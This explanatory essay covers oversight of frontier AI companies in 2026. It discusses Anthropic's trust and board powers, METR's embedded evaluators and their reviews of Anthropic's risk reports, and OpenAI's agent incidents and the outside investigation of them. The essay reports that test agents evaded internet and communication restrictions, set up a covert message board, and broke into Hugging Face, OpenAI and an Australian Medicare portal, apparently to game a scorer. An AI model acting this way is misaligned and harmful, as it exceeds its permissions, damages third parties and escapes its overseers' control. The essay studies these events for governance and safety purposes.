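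The duty allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it. They could probably defend either releasing or withholding almost any model as a fair balance, because nobody can measure the long-term benefit of humanity as accountants measure profit. Anthropic conceded early on that the legal form makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders, and gave this as its reason for adding the trust.

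### Who decides on a release

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that a decision about releasing a powerful but dangerous model go to the board. They were discussing the prospectus, which deals mainly with shares, votes and finances. Such a rule would more naturally belong in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety policy.

The October 2024 version of that policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying the policy out. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders. If the two executives decided to deploy a model, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's approval. This fits Frazier's observation. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so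 its present procedure may differ.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and Anthropic cited his experience in helping more than 35 new medicines through development and approval in a heavily regulated industry. He has presumably seen many products held back for lack of evidence. However, no attorney general has negotiated with Anthropic anything like OpenAI's written acknowledgment to two states that its safety committee can halt a release.

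A majority of directors could hold back a launch even without a special rule, because a company's board can overrule its executives. But without such a rule the directors, like those on OpenAI's committee, might have to notice any problem themselves before the launch.

### A dispute over one model

Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a new model in two weeks. Tests show that the model occasionally gets around its restrictions. The chief executive and the scaling officer consider the remaining risk acceptable, but the trustees do not.

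The trustees would have to know about the test results before they could object. Part of their job is to advise the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks, so they have a reason to ask. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, says the trust also has the right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. That would help, but a serious review would probably take longer than two weeks.

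The trustees could put their objection to Amodei and the board within a day or two. He might well give way, since overriding five prominent outsiders the company had presented to investors as guardians of its mission would look terrible if it became public. If he went ahead anyway, the trustees could urge the three directors they had elected to call for a board vote, which a board can hold within days. The trustees could not tell those directors how to vote. Gadinis stressed that the trust has no control over the directors' everyday decisions, and that its only recourse is "the effort of removing directors".

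If two of the three agreed with the trustees and one sided with management, the trust could replace the dissenter. Delaware law usually lets a shareholder act by written consent, without a meeting, so the removal might take a day unless Anthropic's charter rules this out. Finding a successor who understands the evidence and wants to join a board in the middle of a dispute would more likely take weeks. The trust would then have three votes out of seven. If the director in the seventh seat also backed the release, the trustees could not remove that person without the nominating committee's consent.

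Management would probably have released the model by then. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use lasted 24 hours, and the trust can't exercise any of its formal powers that quickly. Prevailing after the release would still help, because Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But withdrawal could not undo what the model had already done.

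With four votes, the directors could order a delay and dismiss Amodei if he refused. The trust itself could do neither. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", and the powers NDTV Profit found in the prospectus are no broader. A dismissal could set off a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI after Altman's dismissal in 2023. Anthropic's founders would be in a stronger position than Altman was, because they control the shareholder vote.

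### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' agreement. A Yale professor and lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini called this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Critics found it alarming, partly because the details were secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also quoted the lawyers' explanation that the company, and groups of large and long-standing stockholders, can enforce the trust agreement. This gives little recourse to members of the public who think the trustees are neglecting humanity's interests.

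The complaint about secrecy is now much weaker. The company's charter became public before the share offering, though it left some things unclear. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* read one clause as making the Class T share permanent unless the trust decided otherwise, and called that reading "crazy". The prospectus then described the share classes, their votes and what happens if the Class T share ever disappears. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

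On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold "Class E" shares, which let them vote on a few special matters. Their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to staff who will not keep the money themselves, and some of them may care more about safety than about the share price. At OpenAI, however, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. A shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so it would come too late to settle a two-week argument over a launch. But trustees who knew a vote was possible might hesitate to start such an argument.

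Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks such hesitation is good. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) described a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter compare the AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove and who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever suffered boycotts, and several US states sold their holdings in it. It then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

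Fried believes that OpenAI's directors damaged their own cause in a similar way in 2023. He thinks Anthropic's arrangement is better because investors can end the trust, so trustees who face strong opposition will "back off" before they provoke a disaster.

Fried's argument works best if the people who can end the trust are separate from the people it checks. He was speaking in June, before the prospectus was public, and had outside investors in mind. If the founders and their employees can overrule the trust, the threat comes from the management whose safety decisions the trust is supposed to influence, and trustees might back down when they should insist.

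### Power over people rather than decisions

The trust can affect a safety decision only by choosing the directors who might intervene in it, so much depends on the trustees' judgement. Frazier called the selection of five people for that role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which fits trustees such as a former central banker and a global health leader. Trustees with those backgrounds may be excellent at picking directors but unable to tell whether a model was tested well.

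Anthropic chose this design partly for stability. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI on policy and spoke with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, told TheWrap that the founders "don't want their company to fall apart". Trustees who could stop a launch themselves would need technical staff, and every objection would risk a public crisis. A trust that works through directors can influence the company over years with much less risk of a crisis. For example, it could favour candidates who want the most dangerous releases to require a board vote, and those directors would then need only one more director to agree.

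Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, justifies the founders' votes by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Their votes protect Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to take more risks, but offer no protection if the founders themselves misjudge a model. The Los Angeles Times found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to correct the problem.

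As of early December 2026, no such conflict had become public. The trust has appointed directors, but Daniela Amodei publicly praised the choice of Narasimhan, and an appointment that management welcomes is weak evidence of what would happen to one it opposed. Fried told Gioino that another company might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

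## METR inside Anthropic: outside reviewers with the access of employees

Anthropic's trustees can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, which helps only if an outsider can review them properly. The nonprofit METR has reviewed these reports since October 2025. A year later, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Outsiders who work inside a company with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. They can find out what Anthropic knows and publish their opinion of it, but they can't stop a training run or a release. Most of the argument about them has been over how much of the evidence they may also publish.

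### METR's earlier reviews

METR's first review covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR, the public version contained much of the evidence: test results, trial audits of the models' alignment, experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and the behaviour of models already in use. An outsider could therefore follow a good part of the argument without relying on METR. But METR was mainly assessing Anthropic's own claims, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

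In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed nine days later. METR judged the evidence generally clear and asked for more analysis in some places.

The May review was much harsher. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research, in which existing models build new ones. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and because its own earlier research had found that people estimate such things badly. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up in research before models could do all of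 it themselves. Six months later, METR concluded that a large speed-up was under way.

METR had meanwhile run a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

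METR did all this work with the companies' cooperation, so it has to consider whether they will invite it back. In August 2026 it investigated an incident at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

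### The pledge of 12 September and the bargaining that followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down, so he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic would do this at once, whatever its rivals did, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

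Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, however, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one company would carry its secrets to another. One idea was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

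The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the proposed remedies would have had serious drawbacks. An engineer who doubts a safety decision is unlikely to say so while a company observer takes notes, and an evaluator who can work at only one company depends more on that company and can't compare it with others.

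By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position, at least towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that reviewers it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new reviewers. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. It is unclear why Anthropic changed its position, though Amodei's public promise must have made the earlier demand hard to defend. Evaluators had also published an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that listed control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

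### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as the company's risk assessment teams do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is concerned about sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when a question requires it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded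 team's work.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it may say so publicly without revealing what was removed. This right is useful because a public complaint would embarrass Anthropic just after its share offering, but readers still couldn't judge which side was right.

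Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access and freedom than METR, which is in the highest of its three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards.

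A new evaluator therefore has to submit its criticism to Anthropic for approval before it can earn the right to criticise freely. One reason for this requirement is that an inexperienced evaluator writing about weapons could reveal dangerous information without realising it. But the requirement also rewards newcomers for being agreeable. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so explicitly.

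Anthropic said evaluators need expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. It did not include the power to stop a decision. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use internally, it could tell Anthropic's executives and the public, but the executives would still decide whether to use it.

### The October review: low risk, weak proof

METR published two substantial pieces of work on Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement. Both were done under earlier arrangements, so neither tests the new terms.

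The first review, on 20 October, concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

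The argument the reviewers had to assess, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being caught. Later claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

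Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

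That last doubt weakens the whole finding, because a check that might miss a real problem provides little reassurance when it finds none. METR had to fall back on its own view of what the models could do. Limited capability will become a weaker reason for reassurance with each better model, until it no longer holds, and METR found the safeguards and alignment training that ought to replace it unconvincing.

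The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reader with only the public version would have been too confident in it. This is the clearest benefit of confidential access in any of METR's reviews of Anthropic, and it came from reading one document, without access to Anthropic's offices or staff credentials.

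### The November assessment: how fast Anthropic is improving its models

The faster capability grows, the sooner limited capability stops being a good reason. If models speed up AI research, each model helps produce its successor sooner, and the company has less time to check it before starting work on the next. The end point, where AI designs its own successors without people, is called recursive self-improvement.

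METR staff studied AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the project began well before the embedding pledge and is separate from it.

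METR worked for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company, and forecasts for future models. The scores covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

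METR measured Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate.

The result depends somewhat on the method. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are, in which case comparing them would hide some of the improvement. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast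 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems that a computer can mark. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the causes simply add up, a company moving at twice its old speed would move at about 1.2 times that old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but thought that factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. As Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the timing fits an important role for AI, since the acceleration began around when Claude became good enough to write code unaided for hours. Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research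 work from start to finish in early 2026, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The number came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on similar evidence. Even if the staff are right about their own tasks, a twelvefold gain on those tasks and a twofold gain overall would suggest that something else limits the pace of research.

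Rodriguez considered the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found a speed-up of only about 1.4 in the test scores. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Both may be right, since Ord had no way to examine the evidence that METR found more persuasive.

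### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A factor of two matters because Anthropic had chosen it as a warning line. By the time AI enabled the company to make two years of progress in one, it planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything in its own AI development. Anthropic sets this line even though it is the company being assessed, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to its safety policy.

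In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

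Anthropic's best estimate, 1.97, did fall below two, as it reported. But Anthropic publicly stated as fact what it privately treated as an open question, even though being above or below two would have consequences. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for omitting the uncertainty, because a competitor could learn very little from it.

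Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's work, but it let the comparison stand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, went further. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she read the report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company had crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

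Rodriguez reported that Anthropic later agreed, saying in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the line, judging by the current pace and what it expected from its next models. METR may have influenced this, but there are other explanations. On the day METR published, McCandlish had promised the company's own analysis. The models were also still improving, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

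The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications, not what it would do next. Crossing the line need not slow the company down. In a list of complaints, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the current safety policy no longer commits Anthropic to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. thezvi discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

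### The redacted evidence

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted information. The conclusions did depend on it, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. For example, readers can't see the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so they have to take METR's word that it found nothing likely to hold back further progress.

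METR acknowledged that this was unsatisfactory. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Readers can trust a summary of a difficult judgement like this one less safely than a summary of a clear measurement, because another competent team might have reached a different conclusion.

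McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called it a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

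Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made the case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, evaluators can usefully produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

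She gave three reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and they have much less to gain from speed than employees do. Publishing the evidence also exposes the evaluators to scrutiny, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

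McCandlish's defence is strongest against the first reason. Rivals that copy evidence about monitoring or alignment become safer, but evidence about why research has sped up would make them faster, and Cotra herself wants the industry to slow down. She also accepts that evaluators will have to work around some redactions made to protect intellectual property. So the November assessment was probably the hardest case for her principle.

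Her third reason still applies in full. Ord's objection improved public understanding of the test scores because he could see them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding, but was convinced by it after checking it against public data. Outsiders can't challenge or check the redacted evidence in the same way. Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator or a government body and let them say whether they agree with METR. This would test METR's judgement while protecting the roadmap, although most scientists still couldn't see the evidence.

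The new terms may not settle the dispute. Redactions of the embedded team's reports have to fall into narrow categories, but Anthropic's examples of what it can't share publicly include information about computing power and training. Evidence about the speed of AI research consists largely of such information, so even a narrow category could cover most of what the six evaluators want to publish.

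### The comparison with bank examiners

In his pledge, Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October but admitted it was imperfect. A large bank understands its risks better than any outside observer can, so examiners work on site, where they can notice dangerous risk-taking in time.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Employee-level access also brings a large volume of documents, and Krell expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up while something important goes unreviewed. In the November assessment, two and a half people took eleven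 weeks to study one main question. At that rate, six people could study perhaps eleven such questions a year if they did nothing else, and Mythos Preview alone raised several before its release.

Krell still preferred six evaluators to none, and called the arrangement a pilot. A small team that chooses its questions well can learn a lot, as METR did with the August report, but it can't assure anyone that the areas it didn't examine are free of problems.

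A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change its practices. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The terms strengthened METR's right to publish, but Anthropic granted them and no law requires it to keep them. METR can, however, tell the public that a company's report was misleading, whereas bank examiners' findings about a particular bank normally stay confidential.

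Legal power has not protected bank examiners from capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with the New York Fed's staff, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. Although the banks did not employ the examiners and could not fire them, the examiners worked among bankers every day, depended on them for information, and had superiors who did not welcome disagreement.

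METR's staff may be more exposed to this than the examiners were. METR has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. But a strict rule of that kind would make it hard to recruit reviewers, because few people understand frontier models well enough to find the flaws in a risk report, and many of them know each other.

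METR's record so far doesn't look like that of a captured reviewer. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, doubted its methods in October and said in November that its public report understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed its mind. But this record comes almost entirely from people who visited or read documents, and reviewers who stay are captured slowly. METR could rotate the six, as bank regulators rotate examiners, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. It could also have colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic challenge the team's drafts, but under the present rules those colleagues can't see the evidence.

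## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the outsiders asked to examine them

Two METR researchers went to OpenAI to investigate how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests. Their visit came eleven weeks before Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have desks in its offices. OpenAI later disclosed many more incidents, and in November it agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its models. It has published an unusual amount about how its own checks failed, but outsiders have had little chance to verify that account.

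### A warning that stopped at one team

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions and turned an internal software service into a message board. One OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage of the service, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board. Their staff fixed the weaknesses they could see, rebuilt the service and let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

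The tests measured how well models could hack software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reported. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator control of a group of its research computers.

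Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of login credentials led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. By then its models had been attacking other companies, and OpenAI itself, for more than a week. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quoted the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said that AI companies and government testers needed ways to contain an escaping AI, monitor it and warn the people affected, and that "none exist today."

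OpenAI had a check that would probably have worked. It used AI monitors to read other models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, and flag dangerous behaviour. These monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on the hacking tests. The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI applies to the models its customers use. OpenAI later estimated that its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because it refers to the monitoring system in use in August, when OpenAI already knew what to look for.

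Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had received repeated warnings of such incidents and had still left a model with lowered safeguards alone for a week. He did not think OpenAI was uniquely careless, though. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found that a miscommunication had given its models open internet access in 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. In three of those runs, a model had broken into real companies. Anthropic's internal checks had missed this as well. This is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose incidents quickly, since other companies can learn from each disclosure where to look.

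OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and changed its rules. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Of these changes, the clearer rules address the failure in May most directly. The Decoder reported that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident, but OpenAI did not say in its August summary whether the committee had asked for the pause in training.

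### Medicare

Hugging Face learned within days who had attacked it, but the Australian government did not hear about a June breach until September. An OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

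If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it waited three months to tell Australian officials. If it found out only in September, it had missed a break-in at a public health service even while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the July incident. Either way, the officials lost three months in which they could have looked for damage themselves. A company that alone decides when to tell a victim has reasons to wait, including embarrassment and a wish to finish its own investigation first.

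OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). California sued the company in November, a year after Attorney General Rob Bonta's office negotiated the powers of the company's safety committee. Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and both leave out any incidents that nobody noticed.

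### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI and its outside investigators both published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. They also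 interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the model that had led the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for what they wanted.

METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use the models, which by the last visit was ten times its original level. The investigators considered this generous, but it made the pace of their work depend on the company they were investigating.

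Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as Hugging Face had concluded. The agents could already produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

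Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One agent organised much of the work and gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. A reviewer who read only one agent's transcript might see a small rule broken during a difficult task and miss that hundreds of other agents were working on the same attack.

The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test's design contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outsiders therefore closely examined the agents'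 conduct but not the company's. OpenAI itself provided the account of the team that saw something in May, the leaders who didn't know and the monitors that weren't running.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said that in a fuller inquiry, investigators should be able to search training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened before. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also retrain models without certain parts of the data to see whether the bad behaviour went away. Both would require far more than six days and much more trust from the company.

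OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version had over a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers have to trust them on this, but the investigators were at least free to say so.

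### When the checker is also an AI

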